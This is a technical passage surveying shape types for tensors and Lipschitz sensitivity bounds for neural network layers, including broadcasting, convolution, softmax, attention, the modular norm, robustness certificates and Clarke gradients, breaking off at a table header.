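A tensor of shape `scalar` is a single number, and a tensor of shape `dim(n, s)` consists of n tensors of shape `s`. The shape [2, 3] is therefore `dim(2, dim(3, scalar))`. Definitions and proofs can follow the same two cases. For instance, the L1 norm of a single number is its absolute value, and the L1 norm of a tensor of shape `dim(n, s)` is the sum of the L1 norms of its n parts. The L∞ norm is defined the same way, but with the maximum instead of the sum.

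### Broadcasting, reshaping and convolution

Multiplying matrices only requires two lengths to be equal. Other common operations need more complicated rules.

Broadcasting lets a program combine tensors of different shapes by repeating the smaller one. NumPy and PyTorch line up the two shapes from the right. Two lengths are compatible if they are equal or if one is 1, in which case the library repeats that dimension. A missing dimension counts as 1. nanoGPT, a small language model that Pyrefly's developers use as an example, adds a table of positions with shape [T, D] to a batch of B texts with shape [B, T, D]. The library adds the same table to every text.

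The rule is convenient, but it can hide mistakes. If a program subtracts 1,000 correct answers of shape [1000] from predictions of shape [1000, 1], no error occurs, but the result has shape [1000, 1000]. It contains every prediction minus every answer, a million numbers instead of a thousand. A shape checker catches this only if the program specifies a different shape for the result somewhere.

Broadcasting is even harder to handle when dimension lengths are symbols. If two dimensions have lengths N and M, the result could have length N or M, or the operation could fail, depending on whether either length is 1. TorchLean avoids this problem by requiring both arguments of an addition to have the same shape, so a programmer who wants broadcasting has to write it explicitly.

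Reshaping rearranges the entries of a tensor without changing them, so the total number must stay the same. Flattening each image in a batch of shape [B, H, W] gives shape [B, H · W], so the type must be able to express multiplication. However, one static analyser for PyTorch compares the totals only when every length is a constant, according to its manual, *Supported Operators*.

A convolution slides a small window, the kernel, across an image and computes one output at each position. For an image of height H and a kernel of height k, the output height is

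⌊(H + 2p − d(k − 1) − 1) / s⌋ + 1

where p is the number of rows added at each edge, d is the spacing between the kernel's entries and s is the step between positions. The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down.

Gao and colleagues present a small image classifier that shows how errors arise. On a 28-by-28 image, a 3-by-3 kernel with p = 0 and d = s = 1 gives a 26-by-26 output. The next layer averages 2-by-2 blocks, which leaves 13 by 13. The network has 16 such outputs, so flattening them gives 16 · 13 · 13 = 2,704 numbers. The developer has to work out this total and write it into the final layer. If someone later changes the kernel to 5 by 5, the total drops to 16 · 12 · 12 = 2,304, and the final layer no longer fits. The formula can also give a negative length, such as −7 for a 15-by-15 kernel on a 7-by-7 image, so Refty's type for convolution requires every output length to be positive.

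### When are two shapes equal?

A checker that allows formulas in shapes has to decide whether two formulas always give the same number. This is easy if they contain only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The checker multiplies out both formulas and compares the terms, which shows, for example, that (H − 1) · 2 + 2 equals 2H.

Division with rounding down, which Python writes as `//`, makes lengths harder to simplify. The formula N · (X // N) equals X only if N divides X. For X = 7 and N = 2, it gives 6. This problem is common in code for language models, because attention splits a dimension of length D into N equal parts and later joins them again. The programmer knows that N divides D, but the type doesn't include this fact, so Pyrefly can't simplify the joined length to D. Pyrefly's *Shape Types* advises programmers to suppress the resulting error. Pyrefly's developers have also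 considered letting programmers declare that one length divides another.

No checker can solve the general problem. For any polynomial p with whole-number coefficients, consider the formula 1 // (1 + p²). It equals 1 when p = 0. Otherwise p² is at least 1, so the formula equals 0. The formula is therefore 0 for all whole-number inputs exactly when p = 0 has no whole-number solution. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial, whether such a solution exists.

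The designs therefore have different drawbacks. Pyrefly simplifies both formulas and checks whether the results are identical, which is fast but misses some equalities. Refty searches a finite list of settings, so it always reaches an answer but can be slow. For one image classifier, it took about 200 seconds to search 13,122 combinations of settings on 12 processor threads. In Lean, the programmer can prove an equality that the checker doesn't find automatically.

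Another approach is to test shapes with specific numbers. *jaxtyc*, a shape checker for JAX, gives each named dimension a different prime length of at least 101 and runs only the shape computation. Dimensions with different names therefore never have the same length. But two formulas that are equal for one set of numbers may not be equal for others. For example, a + 2 equals b when a is 101 and b is 103.

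### Dimensions known only at run time

Some lengths depend on data that isn't available in advance. When a program loads a file or removes invalid rows from a table, the programmer can't know beforehand how many rows there will be.

One solution is an existential type, which states that some length exists without giving its value. *The Semantics of Rank Polymorphism* (2019) describes such types as boxes that hide as much of the shape as the programmer wants. A box might hide the length of a list but still guarantee that it is a list and not a matrix, or it might hide the whole shape. Hiding lengths also hides the relations between them. In Futhark, the type `[][]f32` describes a matrix of unknown size, but the two empty brackets can stand for different numbers, so the type can't express that the matrix is square. *Explicit quantification of existential sizes* (2021) describes Futhark's solution,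 which lets the programmer name the unknown size and use the name twice.

A type can record a length that the type checker doesn't know if the program checks that length at run time. For example, Futhark's type checker doesn't work out the size of `[1, 2, 3] ++ [4, 5, 6]`, which joins two arrays. As Futhark's *Size coercions* shows, the programmer can add `:> [6]i32` to state the expected size. The program then compares this with the actual size and stops if they differ. For data from files, TorchLean has a similar function that returns either a tensor of the requested shape or an error message.

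Gradual shape checking inserts such tests automatically. The type checker treats an unknown length as compatible with any other, like the "?" in GSoul. Wherever a tensor of unknown shape reaches code that needs a particular shape, the compiler adds a test that compares the actual lengths. Code after the test can rely on the shape because the program stops if the lengths don't match.

Pyrefly allows unknown shapes but inserts no run-time tests to check them. If a length comes from an ordinary Python integer, Pyrefly treats that length as unknown but keeps track of the other dimensions. A plain `Tensor` without lengths has an unknown shape. Pyrefly also accepts annotations written for jaxtyping, a popular library that checks shapes while the program runs. Errors can go undetected wherever a shape is unknown, and the programmer may not notice that the shape is unchecked. Pyrefly's *Contributing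 to Tensor Shape Support* warns that a faulty shape rule can make every result of an operation unknown without producing a message where the program uses that operation. PyTorch still raises an error at run time if the shapes in a matrix multiplication don't fit, but not if a broadcast is unintended.

### Why sensitivities depend on shapes

Neither Pyrefly's nor Futhark's types include sensitivities, but a sensitivity type for tensors would need the shapes they track. The simplest example is copying one number into n entries. If the number changes by d, all n copies change by d, like the pixels of the brightened image earlier. The change has size d in L∞, √(n · d²) = √n · d in L2 and n · d in L1, so the sensitivity is 1, √n and n, respectively.

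Averaging has the opposite pattern, since a change to one entry has less effect when there are more entries. Average pooling, which replaces each k-by-k block of an image with its mean, behaves the same way. The table gives the Lipschitz constants when the input and output use the same norm and the blocks don't overlap.

| Operation | L∞ | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy one number to n entries | 1 | √n | n |
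| Average n entries | 1 | 1/√n | 1/n |
| Average k-by-k blocks | 1 | 1/k | 1/k² |

If the blocks overlap, the step between them also matters. With 3-by-3 blocks and a step of 1, a pixel that isn't near the edge contributes a ninth of its change to each of nine outputs, so the L1 constant is 1 instead of 1/9. Converting a bound from one norm to another also depends on the number of entries, because the L2 norm of n entries can be up to √n times their L∞ norm.

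Implicit broadcasting affects sensitivity, even though the code shows only a plus sign. When nanoGPT adds its position table to a batch of 64 texts, any change to the table affects all 64. A perturbation of L2 size 0.1 in the table therefore moves the result by √64 · 0.1 = 0.8. A checker that treated this as ordinary addition would report a sensitivity of 1 to changes in the table, which is too small by a factor of 8.

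A type for copying would have to use the same variable in the shape and in the sensitivity, as DFuzz does for loop counts. In the illustrative notation from earlier, it could be

`∀ n. ℝ → Tensor [n] in L2, with sensitivity √n`

If n is hidden and has no upper limit, the smallest sensitivity that is safe for every n is ∞ under L1 and L2, but still 1 under L∞.

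## What type does each layer of a neural network receive?

No released language gives every layer a type with a shape, norms and a sensitivity, so the types below combine rules from separate publications with a few short derivations. Most of the published sensitivities come from research on robustness and training rather than type systems. A sensitivity type system could include each one as a trusted primitive and use the composition rule to derive the rest.

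In the illustrative notation from earlier, a layer that multiplies 784 numbers by a fixed 100-by-784 matrix W could have the type

`Tensor [784] in L2 → Tensor [100] in L2, with sensitivity ‖W‖₂`

where ‖W‖₂ is the spectral norm of W. After training, the entries of W are fixed, so this sensitivity is an ordinary number.

### Linear layers and convolutions

A linear layer computes Wx + b. The vector b shifts all outputs equally and cancels when two outputs are compared, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is the operator norm of W, the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, give its value for L2 and L∞, and Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, also gives it for L1:

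- L1: add the absolute entries in each column and take the largest sum.
- L2: take the largest singular value of W, which is another name for the spectral norm.
- L∞: add the absolute entries in each row and take the largest sum.

The L∞ rule holds because, if no input moves by more than d, output i moves by at most d times the sum of the absolute values of the weights in row i. The output moves by exactly that amount if every input moves by d in the direction that matches the sign of its weight.

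Fuzz's rules already give the L1 and L∞ sensitivities. For example, the matrix [[1, 1], [1, −1]] maps (x, y) to (x + y, x − y). Each variable occurs twice, so the L1 sensitivity, on ⊗-pairs, is 2, the column sum. Each output has sensitivity 2 to an input &-pair, so the L∞ sensitivity is also 2, the row sum. The L2 sensitivity is √2, because (x + y)² + (x − y)² = 2(x² + y²) for every vector, and counting uses doesn't give this value.

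For larger matrices, software has to compute the spectral norm iteratively. An inequality in Nair's paper gives a quicker but looser upper bound, the square root of the product of the L1 and L∞ values. For the matrix above, this gives √(2 · 2) = 2 instead of √2.

A convolution is also linear. It equals multiplication by a large matrix that repeats the kernel's entries in every row, so the same three rules apply. If the image is large enough to contain the whole kernel, the L∞ sensitivity is the largest sum of the absolute values of the kernel entries that feed any one output channel. For example, a kernel that subtracts each pixel from its neighbour has entries −1 and 1, so its sensitivity is 2.

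A layer's input and output norms can also differ. The first layer of a language model looks up a vector for each token, which is a word or part of a word. This lookup is a matrix multiplication if each token is represented as a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. In *Modular Duality in Deep Learning*, Bernstein and Newhouse (2024) measure the lookup's input in L1 and its output in the root-mean-square (RMS) norm, which is the L2 norm divided by the square root of the number of entries. The operator norm is then the largest RMS norm of any column of the matrix. Two different tokens are at L1 distance 2, so the RMS distance between their output vectors is at most twice the operator norm.

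### ReLU, pooling and residual connections

A function that acts on each entry separately has the same sensitivity on a tensor as on a single number, under all three norms. Kim and colleagues list ReLU and several other common functions with sensitivity 1. But GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU used in many language models, multiplies x by the probability that a standard normal random variable is below x. Its slope reaches about 1.13 at x = √2, so a type that gave it sensitivity 1 would be unsound.

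Max pooling replaces each window of an image with its largest entry. This maximum can't change by more than the largest change to any entry in the window, so the sensitivity is 1 under L∞. It is also 1 under L2 if the windows don't overlap. If a pixel can lie in up to m windows, its change can appear m times in the output, so the L2 sensitivity can be as high as √m.

For example, 3-by-3 windows that move 2 pixels at a time overlap at their edges, so some pixels lie in four windows. If such a pixel is the brightest in all four, brightening it by 0.1 raises four outputs by 0.1. The output then changes by √(4 · 0.1²) = 0.2 in L2 norm, twice the input change.

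Average pooling also has sensitivity 1 under L∞. Under L2, its sensitivity is 1/k for separate k-by-k blocks and at most √(m/n) for windows of n entries that may overlap, where m is the largest number of windows that contain the same entry.

A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, computing x + f(x). If f has sensitivity s, the typing rule gives the sum a sensitivity of 1 + s, because x contributes 1 directly and s through f. As with x − x in Fuzz, the rule does not account for cancellation. If f(x) = −x/2, the sum is x/2, which has a true sensitivity of 0.5, but the rule gives 1.5.

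This overestimate matters in deep networks. For 24 residual blocks in sequence, each with an f of sensitivity 1, the product of the blocks' bounds is 2²⁴, or about 17 million. In *Scalable Optimization in the Modular Norm*, Large, Liu and colleagues (2024) avoid this growth by having each of a network's L blocks compute a weighted average, (L − 1)/L · x + 1/L · f(x). If each f has sensitivity 1, so does each block, and so does their composition.

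### Softmax and normalisation

Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities:

softmax(x)ᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / (exp(x₁) + … + exp(xₙ)).

Nair proves that softmax has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2 in every Lp norm, including L1, L2 and L∞. Nair also cites nine papers that take its L2 sensitivity to be 1 and another that reports 1/4.

The proof starts from the derivatives of softmax. As score i rises, the i-th probability pᵢ grows at the rate pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and as another score j rises, pᵢ shrinks at the rate pᵢpⱼ. These rates form a matrix, the Jacobian, which describes how the function stretches small changes near a given point. For a smooth function defined on all inputs, the Lipschitz constant is the least upper bound of the Jacobian's operator norm.

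The absolute entries in row i add up to

pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + pᵢ · (sum of the other probabilities) = 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ),

because the other probabilities sum to 1 − pᵢ. This expression is largest at pᵢ = 1/2, where it equals 1/2. The matrix is symmetric, so its column sums have the same limit, and the inequality for the spectral norm gives √(1/2 · 1/2) = 1/2 for L2.

No sensitivity constant smaller than 1/2 is valid for softmax. When two scores are equal and the rest are far below them, their probabilities are both close to 1/2. At such a point with ten scores, Nair computed a stretching factor of 0.49999995. A type that gave softmax sensitivity 1 would therefore be sound but loose, while one that gave it 1/4 would let the checker accept false bounds. If the network first multiplies the scores by a positive number λ, the constant becomes λ/2.

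Normalisation layers rescale their inputs to keep values in a convenient range. Batch normalisation, common in image classifiers, divides each channel by √(v + c), where v is a variance and c a small positive constant, and multiplies it by a learned factor γ. After training, v is fixed, so the layer multiplies each channel by a constant. Its sensitivity is the largest |γ|/√(v + c) over all channels. During training, v depends on the whole batch of images, so this type doesn't apply.

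Layer normalisation, common in language models, computes the mean and variance of the current input, subtracts the mean, and divides by √(variance + c). Kim and colleagues prove that it has a finite Lipschitz constant. Under L2 and without a learned factor, the constant is 1/√c. Subtracting the mean never enlarges a change in the input, and the division amplifies a change most when the input's entries are almost equal, because the divisor is then only slightly more than √c.

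PyTorch's default for c is 0.00001, which gives a sensitivity of about 316. If every permitted input has a standard deviation of at least v, the sensitivity is at most 1/v. A useful type for layer normalisation would therefore set a minimum on the input's standard deviation, whereas a type for x² needs a maximum on the size of its input.

The table lists the sensitivities. As before, m is the number of windows a pixel can lie in, and n is the number of entries in a window or, for layer normalisation, in the vector.

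| Layer | L∞ | L2 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear or convolution | largest absolute row sum | largest singular value |
| ReLU | 1 | 1 |
| Max pooling | 1 | at most √m |
| Average pooling | 1 | at most √(m/n) |
| Residual connection around f | 1 + s | 1 + s |
| Softmax | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Batch normalisation after training | largest \|γ\|/√(v + c) | largest \|γ\|/√(v + c) |
| Layer normalisation | at most √(n/c) | 1/√c |

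### Why attention needs a bounded range

Attention works on a sequence of vectors, such as one per token. It multiplies each vector by three trained matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value. The dot product of query i with key j gives a score, and softmax turns the scores for position i into weights. The output at position i is the weighted average of all the values.

Kim and colleagues proved that this operation has no finite Lipschitz constant under any of the three norms. They explain the proof for vectors with a single entry. The score for positions i and j is then a · xᵢ · xⱼ for some constant a, and output i is a weighted average of the inputs.

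Suppose a = 1 and the inputs are 0, 100 and −100. The first input is 0, so its three scores are all 0, its weights are all 1/3, and its output is 0. If the first input increases to 0.01, its scores become roughly 0, 1 and −1. The weights change to 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09, and the output rises to about 57.5, more than 5,700 times the change in the input.

The factor also grows with the size of the inputs. When xᵢ = 0, the slope of output i with respect to xᵢ is the variance of the inputs multiplied by a, plus 1/N for a sequence of length N. The variance has no upper limit, so the slope has none either. This is due to the multiplication, as in Fuzz, and not to softmax, whose sensitivity is only 1/2.

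If the inputs have a limited range, the sensitivity is finite. For single-entry vectors between −r and r, Kim and colleagues' formulas for the slopes lead to a short bound. Averaging contributes 1 to the L∞ sensitivity, and the effects of a change on the queries and on the keys contribute at most |a|r² each. The type could be

`∀ N. Tensor [N] in L∞, entries in [−r, r]  →  Tensor [N] in L∞, entries in [−r, r], with sensitivity 1 + 2|a|r²`

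The outputs are averages of the inputs, so they have the same range. With a = 1, the sensitivity is 3 for r = 1 and 20,001 for r = 100.

*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review by Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, reports bounds for full attention that grow with both sequence length and the size of the inputs. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) notes that all existing upper bounds require inputs within a limited range, but argues that this hardly matters in practice because the set of possible inputs is finite. A language model has a finite vocabulary, so its first attention layer can receive only finitely many different vectors at each position.

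Kim and colleagues say a limited range might not be enough, because a finite constant can still be too large to be useful and the range of a later layer depends on the weights of all the layers before it. A type checker would therefore have to work out a range as well as a sensitivity for every intermediate tensor. Layer normalisation makes the range easier to work out, because its output always has an RMS norm below 1 before the learned factor is applied, but it can also multiply the sensitivity by 316.

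Alternatively, the attention formula itself can be changed. Kim and colleagues replace the dot product with the negative squared distance between query and key, and compute both with the same weight matrix. This version has a finite Lipschitz constant on all inputs, with an L∞ bound that grows roughly with the logarithm of the sequence length. In their tests on a small language model, the new formula barely changed the quality of the predictions, and sharing the matrix made them slightly worse.

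### The modular norm

A network's output also changes when its weights change, for example when an engineer rounds them to save memory. In Fuzz, a layer has infinite sensitivity if both its weights and its input can vary. Large and colleagues handle both kinds of change with the modular norm, which they designed to keep training steps at a suitable size as networks grow. Their Python library, Modula, builds the norm along with the network.

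The building blocks are modules, which can be single layers or whole networks. A module M has four attributes:

- a function M(w, x) of the weights w and the input x,
- a sensitivity s,
- a norm ‖w‖ᴍ on its weights, and
- a mass, a number that controls how much the module contributes to learning.

Large and colleagues call a module well-normed if it satisfies two inequalities for all weights w, inputs x and changes Δw and Δx:

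‖∇w M(w, x) · Δw‖ ≤ ‖Δw‖ᴍ

‖∇x M(w, x) · Δx‖ ≤ s · ‖Δx‖

The left-hand sides are the changes in the output calculated from the slopes at (w, x). The first inequality covers changes to the weights, and the second covers changes to the input. When they hold at every point on a straight line between two settings, they also bound the full change in the output between those settings.

For a linear layer, changing W by ΔW changes the output by ΔW · x. The norm of this change is at most the operator norm of ΔW if x has norm at most 1, so limiting the input range again makes an infinite sensitivity finite.

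The attributes of a compound module follow from those of its parts. Let m₁ and m₂ be the masses of two modules and m = m₁ + m₂ their total. If M₂ takes the output of M₁ as its input, the composed module has

sensitivity: s₁ · s₂

norm: max(s₂ · (m/m₁) · ‖w₁‖, (m/m₂) · ‖w₂‖).

If the two modules instead receive the same input and the compound returns both outputs, it is a concatenation, with

sensitivity: s₁ + s₂

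norm: max((m/m₁) · ‖w₁‖, (m/m₂) · ‖w₂‖).

The composition rule works because a change Δw₁ moves the output of M₁ by at most ‖Δw₁‖, and M₂ multiplies this by at most s₂. The change Δw₂ adds at most ‖Δw₂‖. If the compound norm of the two changes is R, the first contribution is at most (m₁/m) · R and the second is at most (m₂/m) · R, so their sum is at most R. The first inequality therefore holds for any positive masses.

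Large and colleagues prove that both operations turn well-normed modules into well-normed modules. Like metric preservation, their theorem guarantees that correct parts make a correct whole. The size of a pair of concatenated outputs is the sum of their sizes, as for ⊗-pairs in Fuzz. Concatenating f with a module that returns x unchanged gives sensitivity 1 + s, and adding the two outputs has sensitivity 1, so the residual rule follows too.

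Large and colleagues' attention module is designed using these rules. The layers that compute queries, keys and values each have sensitivity 1, so their concatenation has sensitivity 3. Large and colleagues multiply the result of attention by 1/3, which brings the total sensitivity back to 1.

However, Modula derives attributes only for compound modules. Whoever writes a basic module also declares its sensitivity and norm, and the library doesn't check them. Large and colleagues describe the sensitivity as an estimate and state when their own declarations hold:

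- **ReLU** has a declared sensitivity of 1/√2. This suits inputs with about as many positive as negative entries, but not all inputs.
- **Linear layers** have a declared sensitivity of 1, and the two inequalities hold if the scaled weight matrix has operator norm at most 1 and the input has RMS norm at most 1. Large and colleagues choose initial weights that meet the condition on the matrix but don't enforce it during training.
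- **Layer normalisation** has a declared sensitivity of 1, which is only approximately right, for inputs of typical size.
- **Attention** also has a declared sensitivity of 1. Large and colleagues prove this for queries, keys and values with RMS norm at most 1, and only if the network divides the scores by the length of the query instead of by its square root, as is usual.

The value for ReLU shows how such estimates can fail as guarantees. If a network has ten layers that each multiply by the identity matrix and then apply ReLU, the declared sensitivities multiply to (1/√2)¹⁰ = 1/32. But vectors of positive numbers pass through all ten layers unchanged, so the true Lipschitz constant is 1. An estimate that is right for typical inputs can be good enough for choosing the size of a training step, but a sensitivity type needs a bound that holds for every permitted input.

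### From a score bound to a certificate

To prove that a label is stable, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, compare the sensitivities of the scores with the margins at that input. Let yᵢ be the score of class i, let Kᵢ be a sensitivity of that score, and let j be the predicted class. The network has a certificate for radius ε if, for every other class i,

yⱼ − yᵢ > (Kᵢ + Kⱼ) · ε.

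A perturbation of size ε can lower the highest score by at most Kⱼ · ε and raise another score by at most Kᵢ · ε. If the margin between them is larger than (Kⱼ + Kᵢ) · ε, the perturbation can't make the other score exceed the highest one. If the margin over any other score is too small, the network abstains.

The sensitivities are the same for every input, so the network's developer can compute them once after training. Certifying an image then takes little more time than classifying it. In Leino and colleagues' tests, certifying all the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, took 0.4 seconds, compared with 5.8 seconds for a method that computes a separate local bound for each image.

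The check assumes that the winning score falls as fast as possible while the rival rises as fast as possible, but a single perturbation may not be able to do both. Leino and colleagues therefore also describe a tighter version, which replaces Kᵢ + Kⱼ with the sensitivity of the margin yⱼ − yᵢ itself.

### A two-layer network in full

A small network shows how the rules fit together. It has two inputs and two classes. Both of its linear layers use the matrix from earlier, W₁ = W₂ = [[1, 1], [1, −1]], with ReLU between them and no added constants. For the input x = (1.5, 0.5):

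1. The first layer gives (1.5 + 0.5, 1.5 − 0.5) = (2, 1).
2. ReLU leaves both numbers unchanged because they are positive.
3. The second layer gives the scores (2 + 1, 2 − 1) = (3, 1).

The network predicts the first class with a margin of 2.

Under L2, each linear layer has sensitivity √2 and ReLU has sensitivity 1. The composition rule gives √2 · 1 · √2 = 2, so the network has the type

`Tensor [2] in L2 → Tensor [2] in L2, with sensitivity 2`

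Each score on its own also has sensitivity 2, so the basic check requires a margin above (2 + 2) · ε. This gives a certified radius of 2/4 = 0.5.

The tighter version first subtracts the second row of W₂ from the first, which gives (1, 1) − (1, −1) = (0, 2). The margin is therefore twice the second hidden value, so this last step has sensitivity 2. Multiplying by the first layer's sensitivity of √2 gives 2 · √2 ≈ 2.83 for the whole margin, and the radius rises to 2/2.83 ≈ 0.707.

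Under L∞, each linear layer has sensitivity 2, so the scores have sensitivity 2 · 2 = 4. Bounding each score separately requires a margin above 8 · ε and gives a radius of 0.25. If we combine the last layer and the subtraction into one linear map with the row (0, 2), the margin has sensitivity 4 and the radius is 0.5.

| | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of each linear layer | √2 | 2 |
| Sensitivity of the scores | 2 | 4 |
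| Radius, scores bounded separately | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Radius, margin as one linear map | 0.707 | 0.5 |
| Distance to the nearest tie | 0.707 | 0.5 |

The separate bounds are looser because both scores contain the first hidden value, which cancels in the subtraction. Fuzz's rules would not account for this cancellation, just as they do not account for x − x being 0. They would count both uses of each hidden value and give the margin an L∞ sensitivity of 8. To get 4, the programmer or the checker has to combine the two rows before applying the rules.

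This network is small enough that we can compute the exact radii and compare them with the certified ones. The margin equals 2 · max(0, x₁ − x₂), so the scores tie whenever x₁ ≤ x₂. The nearest such point to (1.5, 0.5) is (1, 1), at distance √(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.707 in L2 and 0.5 in L∞, so no smaller perturbation in either norm can change the label. The tighter check certifies exactly these radii.

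The L∞ result is exact partly by luck. Multiplying W₂ by W₁ gives twice the identity matrix, and even with ReLU in between, the true L∞ constant of the scores is 2, half what the product rule gives. Leino and colleagues also found the product of the layers' sensitivities loose under L∞, and they concentrated on L2.

The margin in this example is also never negative, so the second class can tie with the first but never beat it. If the network breaks ties in favour of the first class, its label never changes, however large the perturbation. The check still certifies only 0.707 under L2, because it has no information about what happens beyond the tie.

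## What do languages for differentiable programs contribute?

For the two-layer network, the product rule gave an L∞ bound of 4 instead of the true constant of 2 because it ignores cancellation. Derivatives have signs, so they can cancel. A program is differentiable if software can compute its derivatives along with its output. Research on languages for such programs has produced bounds that hold on a chosen region of inputs and bounds that vary between inputs.

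### From slopes to sensitivities

The bound on softmax came from its Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives, over all possible inputs. The same method works on any convex region, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. For all x and x′ in such a region,

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K · ‖x − x′‖,

where K is the largest operator norm of the Jacobian in the region. To see why, divide the line from x to x′ into tiny steps. A step of length h changes the output by at most about K · h, and the lengths of the steps add up to ‖x − x′‖. For a function of one variable, this follows from the mean value theorem, which Dal Lago, Gavazzo and Yoshimizu (2019), in *Differential Logical Relations, Part I*, use to prove that sin x has sensitivity 1. Its slope is cos x, which always lies between −1 and 1.

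The region has to be convex. Suppose a function is 0 on the interval from 0 to 1, 5 on the interval from 2 to 3, and undefined elsewhere. Its slope is 0 wherever it is defined, but its values at 1 and 2 differ by 5.

If the output is a single score, the Jacobian has one row, the gradient. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues, 2022) explains that the right norm for the gradient depends on the norm for the perturbation. An L∞ perturbation requires the L1 norm of the gradient, an L1 perturbation requires the L∞ norm, and an L2 perturbation requires the L2 norm. For example, the score 3x − 4y has the gradient (3, −4), so its sensitivity is 7 under L∞, 4 under L1 and 5 under L2.

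### Slopes at a kink

ReLU has slope 0 to the left of 0 and slope 1 to the right, but no derivative at 0. Software that computes derivatives usually assigns a single value there, and this can give a wrong answer. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere. If the software uses slope 0 for ReLU at 0, it computes a slope of 0 for the whole expression at x = 0.

The Clarke gradient avoids the choice by using a set of slopes. To find it at a point x:

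1. Take nearby points where the function has a derivative.
2. Find every value that these derivatives can approach as the points move towards x.
3. Add all the values in between, which gives the smallest convex set that contains them.

For |x| at 0, the slope is −1 on the left and 1 on the right, so the Clarke gradient is the interval [−1, 1]. For ReLU at 0, it is [0, 1]. The Clarke Jacobian applies the same steps to functions with several outputs, using matrices instead of slopes. Step 1 always succeeds for a function with finite sensitivity on an open region, because such a function has a derivative almost everywhere by Rademacher's theorem.

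Including the values in between restores the mean value theorem. As x goes from −1 to 3, |x| goes from 1 to 3, an average slope of 1/2. The function has slope 1/2 at no point, but its Clarke gradient at 0 contains 1/2. The bound from the previous subsection therefore also holds for functions with kinks, if K is the largest norm of any matrix in the Clarke Jacobians over the region.

Applying the chain rule to the Clarke gradients of a program's parts gives a set that always contains the program's true Clarke gradient but may be larger. Zhou and colleagues' example is a network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), which is always 0. At x = 0, the rule gives [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1]. At any other point, the two slopes are known and cancel, so the rule gives the correct slope, 0. Fuzz's rules would give this network sensitivity 2 at every input.

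### Typed languages with slopes

Some typed languages interpret a function together with its set of slopes. Di Gianantonio and Edalat's *A Language for Differentiable Functions* (2013) and λ_S, by Sherman, Michel and Carbin (2021), both cover functions with kinks. A more recent example, Dual PCF, from *A Language for Evaluating Derivatives of Functionals Using Automatic Differentiation* (2022), extends PCF, a small functional language that theorists use to study recursion.

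Domain theory, the mathematics behind Dual PCF, treats an interval as partial information about a number. The interval [1.4, 1.5] contains more information than [1, 2], and a program given a narrower input interval can return a narrower output interval.

Information about slopes works the same way. A pair of an open interval O and a set of slopes b fits a function f if, for any two points x and y in O, f(x) − f(y) equals some slope in b times (x − y). For ReLU, the slopes [0, 1] fit on the interval from −1 to 1, and the single slope 1 fits on the interval from 1 to 2. Edalat's L-derivative combines every pair that fits f. Its value at each point is the set of slopes that belong to every b whose interval contains that point. Edalat proved that this is the Clarke gradient for functions with finite sensitivity.

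This definition has a direct connection to sensitivity types. If b is the interval [−s, s], the pair fits f exactly when

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ s · |x − y| for all x and y in O,

so f has sensitivity s on O. A sensitivity type with a limited input range therefore contains partial information about the function's derivative.

In Dual PCF, a number has a real part for its value and a dual part for its slope. The paper proves that running a program gives the result determined by its mathematical meaning, and that the real and dual parts of every function one can write in the language are locally consistent. Like metric preservation, this second theorem covers all programs, but it concerns slopes near each point instead of one global number.

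### Computing values and slopes together

Dual numbers make it possible to compute a value and its slope in one pass. A dual number has the form a + bε, where a is the value, b is the slope, and ε is a symbol with ε² = 0. (It is not the perturbation size ε from earlier.) *Deterministic Non-Smooth Safety via Dual-Algebraic Control Barrier Functions* (2026) gives the rules:

(a₁ + b₁ε) + (a₂ + b₂ε) = (a₁ + a₂) + (b₁ + b₂)ε

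(a₁ + b₁ε) · (a₂ + b₂ε) = a₁a₂ + (a₁b₂ + a₂b₁)ε

To differentiate x² at x = 3, we start with 3 + ε, since x has slope 1 with respect to itself. Multiplying 3 + ε by itself and dropping the ε² term gives 9 + 6ε, so the value is 9 and the slope is 6. *Extracting Exact Lie Derivatives Without Backpropagation* (2026) uses the same arithmetic for neural networks in controllers. It proves that this method computes the derivative of any program composed of sums, products and elementary functions exactly, apart from rounding error.

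A slope at one point doesn't bound the change over a region. Laurel and colleagues solve this problem in *A Dual Number Abstraction for Static Analysis of Clarke Jacobians* (2022) by replacing both parts of the dual number with intervals. Their tool, DeepJ, analyses a program without running it on individual inputs. Zhou and colleagues say this work improves on Chaudhuri and colleagues' robustness analysis and on Jordan and Dimakis's earlier method for ReLU networks.

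For x² with x between 1 and 2, the multiplication rule gives values in [1, 4] and slopes in [1, 2] + [1, 2] = [2, 4]. The sensitivity on this region is therefore at most 4. The same rule handles a product of two variables, to which Fuzz has to assign ∞. For ReLU, there are three cases:

- If all possible values are positive, the slope stays the same.
- If all possible values are negative, the slope becomes 0.
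- If the values can be on either side of 0, or at 0, the slope is multiplied by the interval [0, 1].

The two-layer network shows the benefit of this. If each input can move by up to 0.2 from x = (1.5, 0.5), the first hidden number, x₁ + x₂, lies in [1.6, 2.4] and has slopes (1, 1) in the two inputs. The second, x₁ − x₂, lies in [0.6, 1.4] and has slopes (1, −1). Both stay positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. Adding and subtracting them gives scores with slopes (2, 0) and (0, 2). The Jacobian is therefore 2 times the identity matrix, and the L∞ sensitivity in this region is 2.

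If the region includes all inputs, each ReLU can have any slope in [0, 1]. The slopes of the first score then lie in [0, 2] and [−1, 1], and those of the second lie in the same intervals in the opposite order. This gives an L∞ sensitivity of 2 + 1 = 3.

| Bound on the scores under L∞ | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
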